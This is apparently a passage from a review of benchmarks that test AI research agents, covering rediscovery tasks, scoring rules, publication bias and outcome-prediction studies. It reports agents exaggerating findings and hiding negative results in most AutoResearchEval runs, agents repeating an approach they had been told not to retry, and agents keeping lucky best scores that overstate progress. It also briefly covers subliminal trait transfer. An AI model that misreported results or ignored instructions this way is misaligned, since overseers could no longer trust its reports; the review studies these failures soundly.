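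Wang and colleagues also use the source paper as the standard when they analyze why agents fail. They attribute 73.6% of errors to planning. One of the two types of planning error is using a different method from the original researchers, even though the benchmark leaves the method open. A different method is sometimes worse, as when an agent omits a necessary control, but the label does not distinguish bad designs from good alternatives.

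SPOT, a benchmark for finding errors in scientific manuscripts, has the same difficulty. Its answer key contains 91 errors that authors have acknowledged. According to Zhang and colleagues, experts reviewing the results found that a model had caught a real unit error missing from the key, which the scoring had counted as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking unmatched findings before treating them as wrong.

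Most of the contradictions in FIRE-Bench are probably the agents' own mistakes, since the agents used small samples and weak controls. To confirm this, someone would have to run larger versions of both experiments on the same model for a sample of the contradictory claims.

### Judging the research process

AutoResearchEval, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, also takes its 100 tasks from published papers, but most of them do not require the agent's results to agree with the paper's. Thirty tasks have a numerical target. The other 70 are open-ended, and a judge assesses whether the agent's work was rigorous and consistent.

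Before it starts, the agent has to state a hypothesis and a result that would disprove it. After it finishes, an AI judge reads its code, logs, data and report and looks for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the transcript scored 0.53.

The judge's instructions count an honestly reported null result as a strength. The agent that found no racial bias could therefore earn credit for its controls and for admitting its limitations, and lose some for relying on so few usable responses. It would not lose credit merely for disagreeing with the source paper.

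Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of agent software and model on every task, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8. In 78.1% of the 800 runs, the agent exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results. In 20.2%, it persisted with a failing approach, and in 43.8%, it got a good result for the wrong reason, such as a hidden bug or leaked data. FIRE-Bench would give such a run full marks if its final claims matched the paper. The judge's errors affect all these rates, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in categories that require the judge to interpret an agent's reasoning, such as persisting with a failed approach.

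Judging the process reduces the penalty for valid findings that are absent from the source paper, but every question still comes from a paper that reported a result. Fei and colleagues told the model that wrote the tasks not to reveal the conclusion in the problem description. Even so, one problem in their task list is whether zirconium atoms diffuse through certain alloys at an "enhanced rather than sluggish" rate, contrary to the usual view. An agent could reasonably guess from this wording that the paper found faster diffusion.

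The source paper can influence the assessment in other ways. In a case study about how batteries degrade, an agent completed a reproducible experiment, but the analysis faulted it for answering a different question and ignoring the paper's method. That criticism may be fair if the agent departed from its instructions, but it is harder to justify if the instructions left the choice open.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) removes more hints, giving the agent fixed data and a neutral scientific objective. It scores the agent on how well the evidence supports its claims. Four coding agents using the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank reliably. They analysed and documented the data competently but were weak at using controls and at checking whether results held under other conditions and in other datasets. This kind of score cannot replace the recovery rate, because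 an agent can work carefully and still miss an effect that exists.

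## Station: when persistence is rewarded because an answer exists

FIRE-Bench gives one agent a fairly narrow question. Du and Chung instead gave a group of agents the broad question behind a whole paper and let them choose what to investigate, so the agents also had to decide how long to stay with an idea that wasn't working. The agents recovered more findings when a supervisor made them stay longer. However, every question came from a paper whose authors had persisted and found something.

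### Six agents and three papers

The study uses Station, a simulated research community. Chung and Du (2025) introduced it in *The Station*, where they tested it only on problems for which a program could score each attempt. Six agents, running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, propose their own projects, ask a coding assistant to run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 ticks. In each tick, every agent receives an update and replies once.

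The three source papers were oral presentations at ICLR, which selects only a small fraction of its accepted papers for that format. One examines whether a neural network that learned a box-pushing puzzle game by trial and error makes internal plans. Another examines whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure that makes its output in a new context predictable from its outputs in others. The last examines how recurrent networks keep track of time when they have to recall an input after a delay.

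Du and Chung fixed each paper's list of sub-discoveries in advance, then ran Station three times per task and compared it with two other systems. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 has one agent that delegates work to others, and AI Scientist-v2 is an open-source system with a central controller. Both received at least as much experiment time as an average Station run.

| Task | Sub-discoveries | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
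|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a game-playing network | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three versions that used different models.

Station may have done worst on recurrent networks partly because its agents received less help there. For the other two tasks, Du and Chung supplied a trained model. The set-up for the game task came from researchers who had already found plans in such a network, and the question refers to how the plans "guide their behavior". On the recurrent-network task, the agents had to train their own networks. They often drifted into improving the networks' memory, which they could measure with a score, and neglected how that memory works.

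The score measures only recall, unlike FIRE-Bench's F1, so a Station report loses no marks for false claims unless they contradict a finding on the list.

### The Supervisor and the ablation

Du and Chung worried that agents would drop hard questions for easy ones and then persuade themselves that the easy ones were important. They call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They added two mechanisms to counter it.

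The first mechanism is a Supervisor, an agent that stops running experiments and oversees the others. Each of the other agents submits a research proposal and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. If an agent gets negative results and asks to change direction early, the Supervisor is instructed to refuse unless the work is impossible to continue, for example because an essential software package is unavailable. The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 then takes over for three turns and reviews the agent's work as an outside expert.

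Du and Chung then removed both mechanisms and ran the game task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about 8.3 sub-discoveries to 6.4. It fell most on experiments that change the network's plan by altering its internal state. These experiments build on earlier work showing how the network represents its plans, and without the mechanisms agents more often stopped at that earlier work. Projects lasted 55.5 ticks on average, compared with 67.0 with the mechanisms.

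This is reasonable evidence that the two mechanisms together helped on this task, though it comes from only three runs of each version. The mechanisms explain only part of Station's lead, since even without them it recovered three times as much as the best competing system. It is also unclear which mechanism helped. After 71.7% of 92 reflections, agents deepened or checked their existing work, but they might have done so anyway. Reflection helped one agent by changing its course. The agent had been studying how the network tracks walls, and after reflecting it switched to movable boxes, which have more to do with planning.

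The timing also suggests that very long persistence added little. Station had already recovered 61.2% on average by tick 100, before any agent could have completed two 60-tick commitments. The remaining 200 ticks raised the average by only 1.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. If the Supervisor made the difference, it probably did so during the first commitment. Scoring the version without the mechanisms at tick 100 would help test this.

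### Persistence on a question with a known answer

In the arithmetic example, laboratory seven tried three rules for picking out the hardest problems before it found one that worked. A supervisor who forbade giving up after the first failure would have helped laboratory seven, but would also have kept the other nine laboratories working on methods that were never going to help. A benchmark built from the published paper includes the benefit to laboratory seven but not the wasted work at the others.

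Du and Chung chose each question in their ablation because researchers had studied it and found about ten things worth reporting, so an agent that persists has a good chance of finding one of them. The ablation therefore can't show whether a 60-tick commitment helps in research where most directions fail. If enough directions are dead ends, an agent that quits quickly can outperform a persistent one.

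Part of the downside of persistence is visible in the project lengths. If projects last a fifth longer, agents have time for about a sixth fewer of them, and the Supervisor runs no experiments at all. Losing those projects matters little when the next one would probably have been a distraction from a good question, but it matters more when the current project is a dead end and the agent's best hope is to try something else.

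Compulsory persistence could also raise the false claim rate. An agent that must keep testing a useless method for 60 ticks has more chances to get a lucky result. One of the reflection prompts warns against overclaiming, but another lists trying to close off a method that already looks futile as wasted effort. The agent that writes the final report may also leave out negative results unless they matter to the main story. The score ignores most false claims, so it would not show whether the false claim rate had risen.

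One reflection prompt encourages agents to keep their research taste after a failed experiment, citing Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before it won wide recognition. Hinton is a famous example because deep learning worked, and researchers who spent just as long on ideas that failed are harder to name.

### Bad projects within a good question

A good reply to this argument is that the Supervisor holds agents to their own projects, and a good question leaves plenty of room for bad projects. Du and Chung asked one of the source paper's authors, who had studied game-playing networks, to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them (75%) only 1 or 2 points out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. Agents on this task therefore did spend time on poor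 directions, and the mechanisms still raised the score.

Agents that abandon hard questions for easy ones would also do so in research where the answer is unknown. The ablated Station often stopped after locating information inside the network, without connecting it to planning. A rule that makes agents go further therefore addresses a real weakness, wherever the question comes from.

The reply weakens the argument without defeating it. A low rating means the author who rated the proposal found it uninteresting, not that it would yield nothing. The 24 proposals also exclude those that overlapped with the paper, so if the overlapping ones were good, the overall share of poor proposals was lower than 75%. The rater may have preferred the paper's own approach. Du and Chung do not name the rater, and Chung co-wrote the paper. Finally, several agents work in parallel and add their findings to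 a shared report, so one agent can spend 60 ticks on a triviality while another finds what the paper found.

Reports from other research systems disagree about whether agents quit too early or too late. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports that a language model will drop an idea after one negative result, although first experiments usually fail, often because of a bug. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an outer program that stops agents from finishing too soon. It made one agent try more combinations, but the agent still kept the baseline because it had no way to find an improvement.

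An Amazon team had nearly the opposite problem, with agents that kept making small changes long after a direction had stopped helping. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe using agents for twelve weeks to improve two book-recommendation systems, with more than 220 experiments and no published answer to recover. The agents found large improvements, but one spent ten experiments in a row on an extra training objective with almost no benefit. At least six times, agents working on one of the systems tested 100 passes through the training data, despite a written instruction that this had failed and should not be tried again.

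For the more expensive system, Chandran and colleagues added an agent called the Criticizer. If five experiments bring too little progress, it reads the history and tells the researching agent to try a different strategy, whereas Station's Supervisor would tell the agent to carry on. On the cheaper system, 15 series of experiments never met all three of the team's targets at once. The team concluded that the targets conflicted, which, if true, means that persisting would not have helped.

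Agents working on unpublished questions have also persisted too long. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that neither of their two agents abandoned its project and started again, despite repeated negative AI reviews.

Agents probably do both give up too soon and persist with hopeless questions, and Du and Chung's own prompts warn them against both. A rule for when to quit has to balance these risks according to how many directions are dead ends. A rediscovery task can test whether an agent gives up too soon, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can recognise a hopeless question. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes that ability in a benchmark of 82 handmade tasks, as part of a broader category on independent judgment. The best agents passed 76.9% of the tasks in that category.

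### Two questions without a source paper

Du and Chung also ran Station once on each of their two questions without a source paper. These runs had no answer key, but some selection remained because Du and Chung picked questions they considered promising and prepared the experiments themselves. They then reported findings that were either new or matched recent work by other researchers. Wrong, trivial and inconclusive findings drop out at that stage, so the results show what Station can find but not how often it succeeds.

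The first question was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. A "teacher" model told to love cats writes number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them may start to name cats as its favourite animal. Other researchers had already established the effect. Du and Chung gave the agents a summary of it and suggested general lines of work, including how sensitive the effect is to training settings.

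The agents trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. They found that the trait transferred best at middling ranks and less well at low and high ones, an inverted U. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern, and Du and Chung present the agreement as a match with concurrent human research.

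Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that low ranks need a higher rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and the lowest ranks transmitted the trait most strongly. In one comparison, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all free to change did so 3% of the time.

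Du and Chung acknowledge an earlier version of this correction in their appendix. The episode shows that people and agents can reach the same misleading result, so agreement with a human paper is weak evidence that a finding is right. A benchmark that used the paper by Nief and colleagues as its answer key would have penalised an agent that tuned the learning rate properly.

The agents' other main finding on this question has held up better. At rank 128, the trait failed to transfer until the agents trained only the student's early layers. Du and Chung repeated the test with three random seeds. The preference for cats rose from 4.4% to 30.2%, compared with 5.7% in the untrained model, and preferences for four other animals also rose. The agents' explanation, that changes to later layers interfere with the trait, is less certain. Feng and colleagues found that several ways of limiting how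 freely a student can change strengthen transfer, and training fewer layers may be another.

The second question was how to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers, while the model reads the prompt, raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Human researchers had described a similar method after the models' knowledge cutoffs. When Du and Chung tried the change on 1,000 new examples, the same model's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.2%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 17.5 on the original 40. The new examples were easier and left less room for improvement, but the winner's curse also predicts a smaller gain. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the method seems to work beyond the examples the agents used to find it.

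Station's record in mathematics is easier to interpret because it includes the number of problems attempted. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports attempts at 12 construction problems from an existing catalogue and two further case studies, none of which was guaranteed to yield anything new. The agents obtained new results on five problems, including a better lower bound for a problem posed by Erdős, and also found new families of examples for a question about Ramsey numbers.

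## ResearchGym and the NanoGPT speedrun: improvements known to be possible

FIRE-Bench and Station test whether agents can explain something. In much machine-learning research, the goal is instead to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy or training time. To turn such research into a rediscovery task, a benchmark builder gives the agent a baseline, withholds the paper's improved method, and asks the agent to beat the baseline. A program can measure the result, so nobody has to judge whether two findings match.

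### Beating a baseline in ResearchGym

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, mostly for oral or spotlight presentation. They used automatic filters to remove papers that lacked public code or data, needed too much computing power or had no objective measure of success, then chose five of the remaining 90 by hand. The five papers cover learning new categories without forgetting old ones, splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, matching images with text, explaining predictions about time series, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning.

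For each paper, Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the data, baselines and scoring scripts but removed the proposed method. The agent gets a table of baseline scores with a blank row for its own. The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks, including one primary sub-task per paper. A paper's sub-tasks usually test the same method on different data or in different settings.

A GPT-5 agent attempted each paper three times. It beat the strongest baseline on the primary sub-task in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on time series, where the agent improved on the baseline by 11.5%, which matches the average of a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% shortfall on another. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar difficulties, but all these models are now at least about a year old.

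Garikaparthi and colleagues also told the GPT-5 agent the main idea of each withheld method. On two tasks, it implemented the idea and still scored below the baseline. On the reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea correctly, but its program never generated the training data the method needs. Its average return was 71, against 3,395 for the baseline. These were single runs, but they suggest that this agent's main problem was carrying out ideas, so knowing that an improvement existed would not have helped it much.

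### The speedrun benchmark and its hints

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. According to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. Each task starts with the code for one record and asks the agent to match the speed of the next. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

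share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 300 seconds to 280 and the agent reaches 290, it recovers half.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents with no hint and with three kinds of hint about the changes made in the next record. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which generally did best. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

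| Hint | Share of speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 40–43% |
| Description in ordinary language | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Even with an outline of the changes, the agent recovered less than half of the speed-up. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when it attempted complicated changes.

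Newer models' scores on these tasks would be hard to interpret because the models have memorized the answers. In a July study, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, starting from record 12, proposed applying "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. METR therefore based its main results on runs that started from record 78, and found no sign that the models had memorized later records. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, roughly as much as one or two human contributions.

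Other agents have set records. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. On a separate track, which counts training steps instead of seconds, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 runs by Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on techniques that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

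### Attempts that set no record

A chain of records omits every attempt that failed to set one. For a July study, METR interviewed two contributors who had set about 30% of the records, and both said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. For a record that cut training time by 0.7%, one contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours on mostly unsuccessful exploration.

Another record, a 3.1% improvement, came after a contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, of which one worked. Taken at face value, that is a base rate of about 3%. But the figure relies on the contributor's memory, and METR asked about those days because they had produced a record. Including days that produced nothing would lower the rate, while counting good ideas that the contributor tested badly as successes would raise it.

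The missing attempts also affect estimates of how much work progress takes. METR estimates that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, but this leaves out people who tried and never set a record. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and these are hard to judge because METR could not tell how many failed attempts came before them. Agent logs that keep failed changes can supply some of the missing attempts.

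Every task in the benchmark also starts from code that set a record, so agents never have to build on their own bad choices. Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini build on its own earlier work, with all three hints. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the real record instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up.

### Guaranteed headroom

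Headroom is the gap between a task's baseline and the best attainable result. When a benchmark builder withholds a method that works, the headroom is guaranteed to be at least as large as the method's true gain. An agent can infer that an improvement exists and can often estimate its size.

Suppose the baseline scores 80 points, the published method scores 83, and an agent has reached 80.5. In ordinary research, that half-point might be the largest possible gain. An agent that knows the published score can tell that a much better method exists, so it has reason to try a different approach. It can also stop when it reaches 83, whereas a researcher without that information could spend another week looking for a gain that doesn't exist.

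How much the agent knows about the possible improvement depends on the benchmark. ResearchGym gives it the baseline scores but not the published method's score. Garikaparthi and colleagues say they excluded some papers that improved on the baseline by only one or two points, so an agent that knew this might expect a larger gain. That expectation would sometimes be wrong, since the published method for materials-science text gains only about one point on one of its two measures.

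Prime Intellect's agents had less guidance. They had the reference result of 3,500 steps, and the team had to tell them to keep going after beating it. Claude Code also stopped several times because it concluded that it had run out of useful ideas. After one restart it found a newly published human technique, which became part of its best result in that session. Stopping had been a mistake, but the agent had no way to tell how much improvement remained. METR's agents had the same problem, so METR prompted them to continue until they had used a large budget. People had already beaten record 78 by then, but the agents did not have this information.

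A known target helps most when an agent is good enough to act on it. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym failed even when it knew the main idea, so telling it the published score would probably have made little difference. A benchmark builder could measure the effect in stronger agents by showing the published score to half of them and hiding it from the rest.

### When the published target is too high

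Using only tasks where improvement is known to be possible raises measured success. The winner's curse can lower it, because when a published result overstates the true effect, an agent may find that effect and still fall short of the target.

Suppose the baseline scores exactly 80 and a new method's true score is 82. Randomness in training adds an error to each measured score of the new method, with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers publish only when the measured gain is at least 2.5 points, about 31% of experiments on this method lead to a paper, and the average gain reported in those papers is 3.1 points. One such paper reports a score of 83, which is a gain of 3 points when the true gain is 2.

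Suppose an agent now rediscovers exactly the same method, and the benchmark requires a score of at least 83. If the agent measures the method once, it passes only when luck adds a full point, which happens 16% of the time. Averaging eight runs is more careful, but it cancels most of the luck and lowers the chance of passing to about 0.2%. An agent that submits the best of five runs passes 58% of the time.

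ResearchGym's preference for larger gains could make the inflation worse, because a paper with a small true gain is more likely to pass the filter if its measurement was lucky. Some of the benchmark's published gains are also not much larger than the variation between runs. On one measure for the time-series task, the published method beat the baseline by 0.015, and the baseline's standard deviation was 0.013.

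Garikaparthi and colleagues reran the withheld methods and got close to the published scores, which is good evidence against large errors. It is weaker evidence against luck in the choice of test data, because a method that happens to suit the test set will do well on it every time. An agent using the same method would benefit from the same luck, but one using a different and equally good method would not.

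The speedrun is less vulnerable. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version in which each record must hold on average over eight runs. Zhao and colleagues also re-timed the human records on the hardware their agents used, so an agent did not have to match a lucky time from another machine.

Agents can inflate their own results in the same way. METR's agents kept their best score so far, which seemed to show progress for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When METR remeasured the two models' final programs, neither was faster than the baseline. Without the second measurement, a benchmark that required only an improvement would have counted both as successes.

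### NatureBench and the choice of scoring rule

*NatureBench* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to 90 tasks from journals in the Nature family. Every source paper had to claim a state-of-the-art result. An agent has four hours to develop a method, and its score is the relative gap

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best. It matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks, and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

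The 10% threshold makes success impossible on some tasks. If a published method is 95% accurate, an agent would need an accuracy above 104.5%. Agents also have an advantage, because they can submit repeatedly and see their gap to the published score each time. This shows them how much room for improvement remains and lets them choose whichever variant happens to do best on the hidden test data.

To check its tasks, NatureBench gave two models the source papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. A reproduction counted as a success if it scored no more than 5% below the published result, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 30 of the 90 tasks. On the 16 tasks where both models succeeded, the median gap was only about 0.3%, which NatureBench takes as confirmation that the published scores are accurate. However, if a published score were inflated by much more than 5%, a faithful reproduction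 would count as a failure, and the task would not be among those 16. NatureBench attributes the failures to limited resources and the agents' abilities. That may well be right for most of them, but the test can't separate those causes from an inflated published score.

The next table compares four scoring rules on the earlier example, where the baseline scores 80, the true improvement scores 82 and the paper reports 83. The first two rows give average scores, and the last two give the chance of passing with a single measurement.

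| Scoring rule | Agent's change has no effect | Agent finds the true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score divided by published score | 96% | 99% |
| Share of the published gain recovered | 0% | 67% |
| Reach the published score | 0.1% | 16% |
| Beat the baseline | 50% | 98% |

Dividing an agent's score by the published score overstates success, because just running the baseline earns most of the credit. ResearchGym reports this ratio, and Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that many scores above 0.9 are worse than the baseline. The GPT-5 agent's best run on learning new categories reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the published method. The ratio is 0.91, but the share of the published gain recovered is about −5, because the agent scored 6.4 points below the baseline and the published gain was 1.2 points.

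When the published score is too high, requiring the agent to reach it understates the agent's success rate. Measuring the share of the published gain that the agent recovers also gives too low a result, but an agent that finds the true effect still gets most of the credit. Checking only whether the agent beat the baseline avoids the inflated target but can count useless changes as successes. An agent that tries five useless changes and keeps the best measurement will appear to beat the baseline 97% of the time.

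The share of the published gain that the agent achieves is the most informative of these scores if the benchmark builder remeasures the baseline, the published method and the agent's method under the same conditions. Like any rediscovery score, it still leaves out research directions that failed.

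## Predicting which research idea will work, on published and unpublished ideas

A researcher who could predict which ideas will fail would run into few dead ends. Rediscovery tasks barely test this ability, because the benchmark builder has already chosen a productive direction. Prediction studies test it directly by describing an idea to a language model without the results and asking how well the idea will work. Most of these studies take their ideas from published papers, so publication bias can inflate their scores too.

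### Pairs from one paper's results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models to predict which of two ideas with the same goal would work better. For example, a model given two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules had to predict which one would succeed more often on a set of benchmarks.

The ideas came from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model extracted the methods' scores from each paper's results tables and summarised each method without its results. For baselines, it based the summaries on the papers that introduced them, because authors often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably.

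Wen and colleagues paired methods only if they came from the same paper, since different papers may use different experimental settings. The winner of a pair is the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. They had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

Their system searches earlier papers for relevant evidence, then uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to choose between the two ideas. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The system judged each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and a model that picks the same idea both times but has no predictive ability scores 50%.

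Drawing pairs from a single paper creates a selection problem. Suppose a 2025 paper compares its new method with three older ones and the new method beats them all. The table yields six pairs, but the date rule excludes the three that compare two older methods. The new method wins each of the remaining three, so a model that recognised which idea the paper was proposing would get them all right, even if it could not explain why the method worked. The date rule protects against contamination, but it also makes this shortcut more effective.

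New methods usually win the comparisons in real papers. More than 80% of the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined claimed that a new method beat existing ones. Recognising the new method would not help a researcher choose between two of their own untested ideas, because both are new and neither has produced a publishable result.

### How far the shortcut tests go

Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on superficial features, of which the most relevant here is recency. They split the test pairs by whether the newer idea won, the older idea won, or the two appeared within three months of each other, and found similar accuracy in each group. When an older idea wins, the paper's own method usually either lost or isn't in the pair. A system that simply chose the paper's own method should therefore do much worse on those pairs, so the similar accuracy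 is good evidence against the crudest version of the shortcut.

Two other checks have less to do with selection. The system slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions, but could still identify losing ideas with long descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. A system could pass both checks and still recognise the paper's own method from its content.

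Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest 500 ways the ideas their system preferred might differ from those it rejected, such as using more advanced mathematics. For each feature, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the winning idea had more of it with its accuracy on the other pairs. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on the former and 68.5% on the latter, so the system relied on some of these features but was still fairly accurate when they didn't favor the winner.

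However, they first discarded any feature that marked the winner in more than 75% of pairs or fewer than 25%, which left 289 features. This filter keeps a reasonable number of pairs in both groups, but it also removes the features that would be most useful as shortcuts. If the paper's own method wins more than 75% of the time, the filter would discard the feature "this is the method the paper proposes".

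Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut. The result makes a shortcut in the wording less likely, since GPT-3.5 could probably have learned one. But GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in 2021, so a baseline from 2023 would be as unfamiliar to it as a new method from 2024, whereas GPT-4.1 could recognise the baseline as established and infer that the other idea was new.

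The tests make it unlikely that the system simply picks the new method, but they don't show how much of the 77% comes from recognising it. A direct test would report accuracy separately for pairs where the paper's own method won, lost or was absent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

### Thirty-three unpublished ideas

Because an idea can look novel and still fail in practice, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared AI and human ideas by the results researchers got when they carried them out. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 such ideas, all unpublished. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and the rest from human experts, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one.

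Pairing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, and the system chose correctly in 21 of them (63.6%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%. The system's true accuracy may therefore be no better than a coin toss, or as high as the 77% it scored on published ideas. If it were 77%, the system would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time.

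The result also depends on how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of the 33 lost, a system that always chose the baseline would also score 63.6%.

The fall in accuracy from 77% on published pairs to 63.6% on unpublished ideas may reflect a difference in subject rather than publication bias. The published pairs cover many subjects, including computer vision and robotics, whereas the unpublished ideas are all about prompting. A fairer comparison is with 45 published pairs on language processing, a subset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging and used to compare the system with 25 human experts. The system got 29 right (64.4%), almost the same rate as on the unpublished ideas. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%).

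Publication bias could still have an effect even though 64.4% and 63.6% are close. The confidence interval for the 45 published pairs runs from about 50% to 77%, so a difference of ten points or more could easily go undetected. The experts did poorly on these pairs, which suggests that the winning idea was not obvious from its description.

Reliably detecting a ten-point fall from 77% would take about 190 unpublished pairs. At 103 hours per idea, that is nearly 20,000 hours of work.

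Smaller experiments make larger tests practical. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, such as one on predicting taxi fares. They ran every change for up to 15 minutes and kept all the results, including those where the score got worse. They then gave five models the program, its score and the change, and asked them to predict the new score.

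Without fine-tuning, the models correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 69% to 82% of the changes. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would be right about 57% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but its predictions correlated only moderately with the size of the actual changes (R² = 0.49, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). These results suggest that current models can predict outcomes to some extent without special training, although predicting the effect of a change to a known program may be easier than comparing two research ideas.

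Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes in this dataset to be plausible ideas that would worsen the score, so the failures are not a natural sample. A model may find it easier to spot an idea that another model expected to fail. The proposing models were sometimes wrong, though. GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in a dog-breed classifier, expecting it to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted a large fall, but the score rose substantially.

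### Pairs from leaderboards

Pairing ideas from different papers also avoids comparing a paper's own method with the baselines its authors chose. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. Both methods in a pair come from the same leaderboard and roughly the same period. The test set contains 869 of the pairs and shares no ideas with the training set.

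A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with only 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Like Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

This pairing largely removes the problem of recognising a paper's own method, but newer ideas still have an advantage. Researchers are more likely to publish a method if it beats the current leader, so leaderboard scores tend to rise over time. The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older idea in 18%. In the other 25%, both ideas were from the same year. On the test set, always choosing the newer idea, and tossing a coin when both are from the same year, would give an accuracy of about 67%, higher than GPT-5's.

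The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often guess an idea's age from the techniques it uses. Mule and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 to explain its choices, and the reasons it gave sometimes included that an idea was "more recent". The next table shows how the most accurate version, which gives no explanation, did on each kind of pair.

| Winning idea | Test pairs | Accuracy |
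|---|---|---|
| Newer | 482 | 84.9% |
| Older | 185 | 69.7% |
| Same year as the other | 202 | 65.4% |

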